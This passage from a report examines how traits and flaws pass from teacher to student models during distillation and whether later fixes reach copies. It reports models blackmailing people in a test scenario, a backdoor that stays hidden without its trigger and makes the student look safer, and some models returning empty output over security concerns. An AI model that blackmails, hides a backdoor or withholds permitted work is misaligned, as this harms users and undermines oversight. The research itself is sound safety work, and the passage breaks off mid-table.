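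Conmy's results on negative emotion suggest that a more sensitive filter would not solve the problem. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which often sounds despairing when someone keeps telling it that it is wrong, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model. He used another model to rate every training answer for negative emotion on a scale from 0 to 10, and removed the 1,011 of 20,000 that scored 1 or more. The student still averaged 0.68 in the test, higher than a student that had learned from a Llama model. Combining several passes of the filter removed 1,988 answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs.

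Most of the distressed replies had low scores of 1 or 2, and the student was much milder than its teacher. The experiment shows that the student picked up a weak version of the habit despite a strict filter.

Conmy also tested whether the student identified as Gemma and was acting as it expected Gemma to act. He removed every answer that contained words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and trained a new student on the rest. The new student no longer said it was Gemma, but it sounded just as unhappy. This rules out one simple version of the theory that students adopt a character, although a student could still adopt a character without adopting its name.

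In Conmy's version of the blackmail test, Gemma 4 31B blackmailed someone almost every time, but two of the three students he tried rarely did. A pretrained Qwen model with nine billion weights blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs after training. A Llama model with three billion did so in at most 3 per cent, but it often could not follow the scenario, and nearly half of its attempts in one version of the test broke down into gibberish, so its low score is poor evidence of what it had inherited. Conmy considered whether Qwen, too, had lacked the skill to act on the emails, but found the evidence for this weak.

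The third student, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, has 120 billion weights and had already been trained as a chatbot. It did learn to blackmail:

| Nemotron student | Runs with blackmail (%) |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 4.7 |
| After training on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| After training without the role-play prompts | 26.2 |
| After training with new answers to the role-play prompts | 8.7 |

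The 844 role-play prompts made up 4.2 per cent of the data. Deleting them had no effect, as with Gemini. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with those of a Qwen chatbot that blackmailed in only 2 per cent of runs removed about four-fifths of the increase. Some of the rest may be due to chance or to Gemma's answers to other prompts.

In two sets of experiments with different teachers and students, replacing answers worked much better against blackmail than deleting prompts. The results differed for negative emotion, where the teacher mattered in Conmy's experiment but hardly at all in Google DeepMind's. One possible reason is that the Gemini student already had a tendency toward negative emotion from pretraining, which could have hidden its teachers' influence.

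The attempts with Qwen and Llama failed. The same teacher, prompts and method made one student blackmail people and left another almost unchanged, so a developer who finds no inherited fault in a small student cannot assume that a larger student of the same teacher will be free of it.

### Two experiments on censorship

Chinese chatbots often avoid or distort subjects that are politically sensitive in China. American companies that distil from them want to know whether their own models will do the same, and two experiments in 2026 gave opposite answers.

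Conmy's teacher was Qwen3.5 9B, which denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in the test, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the treatment of the Uyghurs. His student was Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained American model that denied about 1 per cent. He trained it on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts. Another model had first searched these examples for anything politically sensitive in China and found only four to remove. After training, the student still denied about 35 per cent of the facts.

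In the CTGT experiment, Yu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran the teacher on their own machines so that a hosting company's filters would not affect its answers. To measure censorship, they wrote 152 questions about China and paired each with a matching question about another country. One pair covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. Comparing the scores within a pair shows whether a model avoids China in particular or difficult subjects in general.

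On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, the average scores were:

| Model | Questions about China | Matching questions | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

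The other 76 pairs covered politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02 points, while the three versions of GPT-OSS had gaps of 2.58 to 3.94 points. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the student and the untrained model.

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Conmy's student went about four-fifths of the way from its starting rate to its teacher's. A shift of that proportion in CTGT's test would have produced a gap of around 36 points, which 73 usable pairs should easily have revealed. The experiments differ in several other ways:

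| | Conmy | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5 9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained only | GPT-OSS-120B, already trained as an assistant |
| Training prompts | 20,000 on many subjects | Financial reasoning |
| Measure | Share of documented facts about China that the model denies | Censorship score, compared with matching questions about other countries |
| Result | From about 1 to about 35 per cent | No significant change |

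The choice of measure cannot explain CTGT's result. Subtracting scores on the matching questions would hide a student that had become evasive about every country, but the table shows that the student's scores hardly changed on either kind of question. Conmy's measure is more open to doubt. His rate comes only from questions about China, so a student that had become generally unreliable about history could also score badly. His starting figure of 1 per cent comes from a model that had not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant, so some of the rise may come from training the model to answer confidently, whether or not it is right.

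The prompts are a more promising explanation. In the blackmail experiments, a trait passed through role-play prompts, which were related to the test but did not closely resemble it. General chat data may likewise contain prompts related to censored subjects, such as questions about governments, history or protest, that a search for sensitive Chinese subjects would miss. A teacher's answers to problems about discounted cash flow would rarely show how it handles politics. Early follow-up work to Conmy's experiment suggests that general political content may be responsible.

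Differences between the students could matter just as much. A pretrained model has no settled way of answering questions, including those about China, and has to take one from its teacher. GPT-OSS already had one, and training on finance would do little to change it. Earlier training as a chatbot does not always protect a student, since Nemotron had it and still learned to blackmail people. But Nemotron was trained on a much wider range of prompts than CTGT's student.

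CTGT's comparison suggests another reason. The student trained on its own corrected answers became as good at financial reasoning as the one trained on DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's answers added so little in the subject they were used to teach, they may have had little influence on anything else. Training GPT-OSS on Conmy's prompts and his Llama student on CTGT's, then scoring both students with both methods, would show how much each difference matters.

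The news site Semafor, which reported on the CTGT study in 2026, pointed out that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The result may reassure a bank that wants to distil financial skills, but it does not show that general training data from the same teacher would be safe.

Conmy also tried to correct the student by adding 660 questions he wrote about China to the 20,000 general prompts. When Qwen answered these questions, the student denied 48 per cent of the facts in the test, slightly more than Qwen itself. When the answers came from Gemma, which was honest on these subjects, the student denied about 5 per cent, even though the other 20,000 answers still came from Qwen. Only four of those 20,000 had mentioned anything sensitive, so filtering had almost nothing to remove and could not fix the problem, but adding good answers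 on the subject worked. This would be harder to do for a fault that nobody has identified.

### Faults that leave little to filter

*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026), a preliminary forum report, extends these findings from particular opinions and actions to motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards a conclusion it already favours. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5 9B that had already been trained to prefer gambles, and it sometimes invented justifications for taking one. Students learned from both its reasoning and its final answers.

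Six of the students were themselves copies of Qwen3.5 9B. Three learned from the gambling teacher and three from the original model, and each trained on one of three datasets. The first contained dilemmas in which the model could choose a gamble or a guaranteed result. In the second, a rule required the guaranteed result. The third was 90 per cent everyday tasks and 10 per cent dilemmas with that rule. According to koghuashvili, students of the gambling teacher could learn to talk themselves into breaking the rule, even from data in which no answer would break a rule. A filter for violations would have nothing to remove from such data.

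The habit also passed to a Gemma model and to a Llama model that had already been distilled from DeepSeek R1, so the student and teacher did not need to share a base model. But the evidence is one person's forum post, and someone had deliberately trained the trait into the teacher. The data also contained the teacher's full reasoning, so the transfer may be ordinary imitation of a visible style. A filter that judged the quality of the reasoning might catch the habit, while a search for broken rules would miss it.

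The report suggests how faults could spread between companies. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reach its goals by bad reasoning. A developer who avoids that kind of training may still end up with the habit by training a model on the answers of one that has been through it. Good habits can spread the same way. Google DeepMind notes that once a teacher has a desirable behaviour, passing it to later models should be easier than training it into each of them from scratch.

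Developers who cannot rely on a filter can test the finished student, but they will miss any fault their tests do not provoke. Song and Zheng describe an attack in which the teacher has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A clean student acquired the backdoor when it was trained on prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, it refused harmful requests more often than before, so it would have looked safer on an ordinary safety test. The attack needs both a corrupted teacher and corrupted prompts, so it does not show that backdoors arise by themselves in normal distillation. Limiting how much the teacher's probabilities influenced the student delayed the transfer in some tests but did not reliably prevent it as training continued.

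## Whether fixes made after copying reach the copies

A fix can miss a later model even when one company makes both models and knows the cause of the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's chatbots began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, and OpenAI could track it from one model to the next by counting the words.

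Users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not look alarming at the time.

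The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses from Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

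The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, and described a loop that could spread it further. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often in its rollouts. OpenAI then uses rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing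 "goblin" and "gremlin". References to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's preference, the parallel rise and the presence of the words in the fine-tuning data, but it inferred that reused rollouts helped to spread the habit. The parallel rise could have happened without them, because the same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, and a reward given in one condition can directly change behaviour in the other. OpenAI reports no comparison of models trained with and without the reused rollouts, which it would need to separate the two causes.

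OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and users who like the creatures can start Codex without it by using a short command that OpenAI published.

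OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after the filtering. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that deleting examples may not be enough, although filtering is easier when the habit consists of particular words.

### Hosted models and pinned versions

A company that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once, but customers have often built programs around the old behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers change a model's weights, safety rules or serving software without changing the address at which customers reach it, so a customer's program sends the same request and gets a different kind of answer. The paper cites an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Such a fall can happen without the model getting worse at programming, because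 a program that runs the whole answer as code will fail if the model starts adding a sentence of explanation.

Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Login code and database queries were mostly stable, but answers in JSON, a format that other programs read, varied between models. For a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while three later models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. The provider may regard that caution as an improvement even if it breaks a customer's program. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced change. With so few runs, randomness could also explain the difference.

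To avoid such surprises, a customer can pin a version where the provider allows it, by requesting a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to retrain. The customer then misses any correction to the weights until they move to a newer version or the provider withdraws the old one. The provider can still change the filters and software around a pinned model, which may improve or worsen the results. Chishti and colleagues cite three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to its interface. One of them misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests.

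Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what their application needs, test each new version of the model against those rules and block any update that fails. In their example, a new version has to pass more than 95 per cent of the tests on database code, produce valid JSON every time and cause no security violations. These checks could delay a fix. If a new version no longer had a dangerous behaviour but sometimes produced invalid JSON, the customer would keep the dangerous version until someone adapted the prompts.

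### A correction to Phi-4 and its descendants

A developer who publishes weights can replace the published files, but not the copies that people have already made. Microsoft's Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, is a well-documented example because several people who built on it recorded how they handled a fault in its tokenizer and chat template.

Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, reported a fault in Phi-4's tokenizer on 10 January on the website of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software. The tokenizer used its end-of-text marker to begin a text, to end it, and to pad short training examples to the length of longer ones. According to the Hans, Phi-4 should have ended its answers with a separate end-of-turn marker, and the mistake left stray markers in the output. Willison, in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, wrote that this explained the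 odd endings he had been seeing. The chat template also always opened a new turn for the assistant, even when the software had not requested one.

The padding fault could do lasting damage. Training leaves padding out of the loss, so if the padding marker is also the end marker, training ignores the real endings too, and the fine-tuned model may never learn when to stop. Someone who had fine-tuned Phi-4 with the faulty file could not fully repair the model by replacing the file. They would have to train again because the weights had not learned to end an answer.

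Microsoft tested the Hans' corrections before adopting them. A user asked whether changing the markers could make the model stop too early or write incoherently. Replying for Microsoft in *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, gugarosa said that some of Phi-4's pretraining had involved the end-of-text marker, which could cause such problems, and that this was one reason for the delay. After Microsoft adopted the changes, someone complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that it had taken almost a month and that many people now had a faulty version and "will probably never update it".

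Some makers of derived versions applied the fixes. bartowski's *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of phi-4* lists the tokenizer fixes among the changes to a set of quantized versions, and calcuis, in *Update README.md*, credits Unsloth's guide for the same repair. In *Update*, eleius told the maker of a quantized version that Microsoft had adopted the changes the day before. The maker had already made all of them except the padding marker change, which they believed mattered only in training. Another maker, who had modified Phi-4 to remove its refusals, applied the fix after a user asked for it in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, but had not yet checked that it worked. Microsoft's own fine-tune, *Phi-4-reasoning*, has the corrected padding marker.

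Other makers left no comment, but their settings show which version they had. Microsoft's *generation_config.json*, which lists the markers at which software should stop generating, originally listed both the end-of-text and end-of-turn markers and set no padding marker. After the fix, it listed only the end-of-turn marker and used a spare token for padding. The tokenizer's *special_tokens_map.json*, also from Microsoft, has the same two corrections.

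Four derived versions have the same kind of settings file, *generation_config.json*. rootflo's version is a copy of another user's quantized version, and kostakoff's is a duplicate of Microsoft's model. 1024m's is a fine-tune made with Unsloth's software, and tjsw's uses the Llama design, to which Unsloth had converted Phi-4.

| Version | Markers that end an answer | Padding marker |
|---|---|---|
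| Microsoft, before the fix | End of text and end of turn | None |
| Microsoft, after the fix | End of turn | Spare token 85 |
| rootflo | End of text and end of turn | None |
| kostakoff | End of turn | Spare token 85 |
| 1024m | End of turn | Spare token 87 |
| tjsw | End of text and end of turn | Spare token 85 |

rootflo's copy still has the original settings. The fine-tune by 1024m uses the padding token that Unsloth had chosen, so its maker probably got the fix from Unsloth rather than from Microsoft.

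The fix had a fault of its own. According to a later proposal on the page for Microsoft's *phi-4*, the model could answer correctly and then continue with unrelated text until it reached the length limit. Phi-4 ends many short answers with the end-of-text marker, but the corrected file no longer made software stop there. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model gave that marker a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn marker 0.27. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore chose the end-of-text marker and kept generating. Microsoft proposed restoring end-of-text as a stop marker and keeping the other changes.

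A copy that had missed the first fix was therefore better off in one respect. rootflo's version would stop at either marker, while kostakoff's duplicate of the corrected model had the new fault and needed another update. tjsw's version already had the combination that Microsoft later proposed. The fine-tune by 1024m may lack the new fault, because its own training could have taught it to end with the other marker.

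In these cases, the fix spread through a blog post, users' requests and attentive makers. It was easy to adopt because most of it involved editing small text files. If Microsoft had corrected the weights instead, owners of exact copies would have had to download the model again, makers of quantized versions would have had to repeat the conversion, and makers of fine-tunes would normally have had to repeat their training. The cases do not show what share of Phi-4's descendants still have the old files, since makers who adopted the fix had a reason to mention it and those who ignored it usually left no record.

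### Updates and warnings on Hugging Face

Corrections can be slow to reach even the source model's own download page. Developers often keep the training code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and publish the weights on Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream GitHub repository*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) studied how closely updates to the two sites are synchronized. They matched 904 language models with 325 GitHub repositories and compared the dates of about 17,000 changes on Hugging Face and 140,000 on GitHub. They included only models with at least 10,000 downloads, which tend to be better maintained than others.

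On average, changes on GitHub took 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face. The researchers sorted the models into eight patterns of activity. In the most common, which accounted for 39.4 per cent of the models, work on the two sites overlapped little, and often one site was inactive while development continued on the other. For example, the developer of an Indonesian language model made several changes on GitHub in July and August 2020, including switching the base model in the code. Nothing changed on Hugging Face until late September, and then only a few of the updates appeared there.

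The study measured when changes happened, not whether a particular correction moved from one site to the other. In one example, two changes to a family of programming models called Magicoder were nearly eight months apart. The earlier change was to the licence and chat template on Hugging Face, and the later one was to a citation on GitHub, so the gap is not a delayed fix. Ajibode and colleagues also report that some fixes never reached the other site, and an average delay cannot include those.

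In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied where known security faults in model files, such as malicious code, had spread, rather than faults in learned behaviour. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used the base-model labels on Hugging Face to find the models' sources and fine-tunes.

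Code in 5,040 GitHub repositories referred to 3,757 (22.1 per cent) of the flagged models, although the warnings were public. A reference does not prove that anyone is in danger, and developers use the most-referenced model mainly for automated tests. But the researchers also analysed 1,156 program files for recurring patterns and found none in which the code checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

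Only 136 of the flagged models had fine-tunes that named them as the source. The database had flagged 43 of these 419 fine-tunes, about one in ten. This share is not a reliable estimate of how often the fault passes on. An unscanned fine-tune cannot have a flag, and someone who fine-tunes a model saves the result in a new file, which may not contain the code hidden in the old one.

Nguyen and colleagues give the most detail on the descendants of distilbert-student, a text classifier flagged for unsafe code and downloaded more than 655,000 times. Only four of its 24 fine-tunes had moved to a safer file format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, though several triggered warnings. The safer format was available to all of them, but each maker had to adopt it separately. The researchers point out that warnings stay attached to the files a scanner has checked, while people keep reusing the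 model elsewhere.

### Students of a corrected teacher

A student model has no technical link to its teacher once training ends, so the student's owner cannot install a fix made to the teacher. To get the fix, the owner would usually have to collect new answers from the teacher and retrain the student, which they will do only if they know the old answers were faulty.

Stored answers can pass on a flaw long after the teacher has been fixed, because they reflect the teacher as it was when it wrote them. Suppose the makers of Cedar, the student in the earlier example, had published the answers they collected from Alder in March. Another firm that trained a model on those answers in December could still teach it to agree with wrong doses, seven months after Alder's developer had fixed the problem. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data may be a real case, if they came from rollouts that earlier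 models had written.

### Finding a model's descendants

A developer who wants to tell the maker of every descendant model about a fix cannot get a complete list from public records. Ogawa and colleagues point out that naming a base model on Hugging Face is optional and that the site has no way to verify the name given. Uploaders may leave the source out, name the wrong one or republish someone else's model without its history. Copies on private servers do not appear in the records. If the maker of a fine-tuned model does not name its source, the source's developer also cannot trace the later generations built on that model, even if those are labeled correctly.

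Ogawa and colleagues developed a method for working out a family tree from the models themselves, without access to their weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and models fine-tuned from it inherit much of that increase. For each kind of task τ, the method takes a set of prompts with answers and measures how much better model m predicts the answers than model f does:

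δ_τ(f → m) = average of [ log-probability per token under m − log-probability per token under f ]

If f is the parent of m, then m should do better on one task, the one its maker used for fine-tuning, and about the same on the others. If f is a grandparent, m should do better on two tasks. If f is a descendant of m, m should do worse on at least one. The method scores each possible parent by the formula

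s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences and δ_min is the lowest. It then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

Suppose that a source model R has an average log-probability of −2.0 on both mathematics and summaries. Fine-tuning R on mathematics produces model A, with −1.2 on mathematics and −2.0 on summaries. Fine-tuning A on summaries produces model B, with −1.2 and −1.5. The possible links have these scores:

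| Possible link | Difference on mathematics | Difference on summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R → A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| R → B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A → B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The true tree, from R to A to B, totals 1.3. A tree in which A and B both descend directly from R totals 1.1, and one that runs from R to B to A totals −0.2.

The researchers tested the method on 25 trees they had built from Llama and Qwen models, with seven or nine models in each. The method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of the models when it used the actual training examples, and for 55.8 per cent when it used other examples of the same kind. A simpler comparison of the models' outputs got 50.7 per cent right, and assuming that every model was a direct child of the source got 31.7 per cent right. In the trees built from the largest Llama model, the method identified only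 23.3 per cent of the parents, fewer than that assumption did.

The results without the training examples matter more for tracing flaws, because a developer looking for descendants will rarely have other people's training data. The method also assumes that the user knows the source model and every kind of task used for fine-tuning, and has access to every model in the tree. Each model must have a single parent, which rules out merges. When the researchers compared the weights directly, they recovered every link in these trees, but not which model in each link was the parent. The method is therefore most useful for models whose weights are private but whose hosts reveal token probabilities. It could help a developer check a suspected descendant, but it cannot find a model the developer does not already know about.

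The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of source models to share information but not fixes. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep its documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, so the duty does not cover many of the models that people copy most freely. Article 20 is stricter but applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A provider with reason to believe that such a system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. Neither article requires the developer of a source model to find the makers of its descendants or send them corrected weights.

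## Whether a fix can be moved from one model to another

Repeating the fine-tuning on a corrected source model costs money and requires the original data, which the owner may have had to delete for privacy. A cheaper option may be to extract the correction and add it to the existing fine-tuned model.

### Adding the difference

As in the backporting that Lin and colleagues proposed, the first step is a subtraction:

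τ = corrected source − faulty source

This difference is a task vector. The owner of a descendant multiplies it by a chosen strength λ and adds it:

patched descendant = descendant + λτ

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term "task vector" and showed that subtracting one can also correct a model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, calculated the change in its weights, and subtracted that change from the original model. In samples of a thousand texts written by the model, the toxic share fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on harmless comments reduced the share only to 1.8 per cent. A random change of the same size had no effect.

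The two-weight linear model from the discussion of fine-tuning shows when addition works. The source had the weights (1, 3), and the second should have been 0. If its developer corrects it to (1, 0), the task vector is (0, −3). The firm whose data never involved x₂ had a descendant with the weights (2, 3), and adding the task vector gives

(2, 3) + (0, −3) = (2, 0)

This model is right on every input and keeps what it learned from the firm's training. But the firm whose examples were all (1, 1) ended up with the weights (0, 2). The same patch changes them to (0, −1), so the model outputs −1 for an input it used to answer correctly with 2. A smaller λ does less damage, but no positive value helps on that input, because the firm's training left the correct answer dependent on the faulty weight.

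In a large network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the others, so a weight change copied from a source model to its descendant has roughly the same effect while their weights are close, and a less predictable one as they move apart. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors, the weight changes produced by fine-tuning on a task, were usually almost at right angles to each other for different tasks. They suggested that this is why several can be added to one model with little interference. Their method requires models of the same design, and they tested it only on models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

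### Transfers between versions

Lin and colleagues tested the addition on Llama 3.0 and 3.1, two versions of an open-weight model with eight billion weights. Each version comes as a pretrained model and as a chat model, and the difference between the two is the fine-tuning. Adding the newer version's fine-tuning to the older pretrained model gave these scores:

| Test | Llama 3.0, pretrained | With the fine-tuning of 3.1 added | Llama 3.0 with its own fine-tuning |
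|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 55.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 17.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 |
| Following instructions | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.9 |
| Advanced science | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Without any training, the older model did as well as or better than its own chat version on every test except advanced science.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the method failed when the checkpoints were too far apart. They took five checkpoints from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. Adding the fourth checkpoint's fine-tuning to the fifth raised its score on school mathematics from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly more than fine-tuning the fifth directly (75.5). Adding the first checkpoint's fine-tuning to the fifth lowered the score to 19.6. The owner of an old copy would want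 to move newer fine-tuning to an older checkpoint, and this could fail too. The third checkpoint scored 24.4 without fine-tuning, 24.0 with the fifth's fine-tuning added, and 60.4 when fine-tuned directly.

The number of training steps between two checkpoints did not reliably predict whether a transfer would work. The third checkpoint came about 329,000 steps after the second, yet its fine-tuning helped the second a little. The fourth came only 6,000 steps after the third, but the developers had switched training data in between, and the fourth's fine-tuning made the third slightly worse. The owner of an old copy therefore cannot tell from version numbers or dates whether a patch will work.

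An owner can also move their own work to the corrected source. Suppose that Alder's faulty weights are A, that training on contracts changed them by c to make Birch, and that the correction is τ. Then

Birch + τ = (A + c) + τ = (A + τ) + c

Patching Birch gives exactly the same weights as adding the weight changes from the contract training to the corrected Alder. Lin and colleagues tested the transfer in this direction. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to the 3.1 chat model. The 3.1 model's score on a Turkish test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the fine-tuned 3.0 model's. The same procedure for Sinhala lowered the score from 33.0 to 32.3, because the 3.1 model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned 3.0 model.

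### When the units are in a different order

A fine-tuned model keeps the internal layout of its source, so a patch made for one part of the source can be applied to the same part of the descendant. Two models trained separately may not have the same layout, even if they behave identically.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, each of which passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into 0. The first unit reads x₁ and the second reads x₂, and the output adds them up with the weights (2, 3):

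output = 2 × max(0, x₁) + 3 × max(0, x₂)

Suppose that the second output weight should be 0. The correction to the output weights is then (0, −3).

Another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Its first unit reads x₂ and has the output weight 3, and its second reads x₁ and has the output weight 2. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so both networks give the same answer to every input, and no test of behaviour can tell them apart. But the patch changes the second network's output weights to

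(3, 2) + (0, −3) = (3, −1)

The patched network still outputs 3 instead of 0 for the input (0, 1), so the patch has not fixed the flaw. It also outputs −1 instead of 2 for (1, 0), which the network handled correctly before the patch.

The remedy is to reorder the patch before adding it. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units, W₂ the weights out of them, and σ is the function each unit applies, then for any reordering P

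W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x)

Reordering a layer's units doesn't change the model's output as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Here P swaps the two units, so the patch becomes (−3, 0). Adding it to (3, 2) gives (0, 2), which is correct.

To find P, a program can compare the weights that lead into each unit. In the first network these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in the second (0, 1) and (1, 0). Pairing the units in order gives dot products that sum to 0, while swapping them gives 2, so the program swaps them. Larger networks have far more possible orders, and reordering one layer affects the match in the next. Finding the best overall order is intractable, so practical methods improve the match one layer at a time. The match is only approximate, since separately trained networks rarely contain exactly the same units.

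Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add a complication. Some of their layers consist of attention heads, groups of units that work in parallel, and a reordering that mixes units from different heads changes what the network computes. TransFusion, the method in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, therefore pairs whole heads first and then the units within each pair. The researchers tested it on two image models with the same design but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned one on four tasks and moved each task vector to the other:

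| Task | Accuracy of the unpatched model (%) | Change after plain addition (points) | Change after alignment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0 | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | −22.0 | +3.6 |

Plain addition also lowered the model's score on a separate collection of images by up to 16.5 points, while the aligned patches lowered it by less than half a point. However, the aligned patches transferred little of the skill. The fine-tuned models that supplied the task vectors scored well above 95 per cent on every task except textures, but the best aligned patch closed only about a tenth of the gap to those scores. When the researchers used ten labelled examples per category to choose a separate strength for each layer, the gains rose to between 1.2 and 10.5 points. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional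 Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026) extends this research to models of different designs.

For now, someone who has distilled a student from another company's model has little to gain from that company's weight changes, even if the two models have the same design.

### A safety patch for public fine-tunes

The transfers described so far moved skills, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tried to move safety. They first measured how much safety fine-tuned models on Hugging Face had lost. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and knowledge and reasoning. Eight models related to the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower than that version on refusing harmful requests.

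That average overstates the typical loss. One of the eight is the pretrained model that the chat version was built from, and it scored 17.5 points lower because it had never had the safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and most of that comes from one fine-tune that lost 14.2. The other six lost 1.3 points on average, and one of them was safer than the source. Four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B refused harmful requests about as often as their source on average, but they also refused many more harmless ones. The researchers chose well-documented models and deliberately included some that had been trained to be unsafe, so the figures do not estimate the loss across Hugging Face as a whole.

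To make their patch, Han and Takahashi ran harmful and harmless prompts through the source and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v that roughly represents the source's reaction to harm. For each weight matrix W that the patch covers, the change is

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

In the source model, this multiplies the part of the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (0.5, 2) becomes (0.6, 2). The changes form a small LoRA adapter, which the owner of any fine-tune of that model can load or remove. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

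On the eight Llama models, the researchers compared the adapter with two earlier methods. RESTA is task arithmetic applied to safety. It trains a copy of the source to be unsafe, subtracts that copy from the source, and adds half of the difference to each fine-tune. SafetyLock leaves the weights alone and alters the activations while the model runs. The average changes in score were:

| Method | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average of the four |
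|---|---|---|---|---|---|
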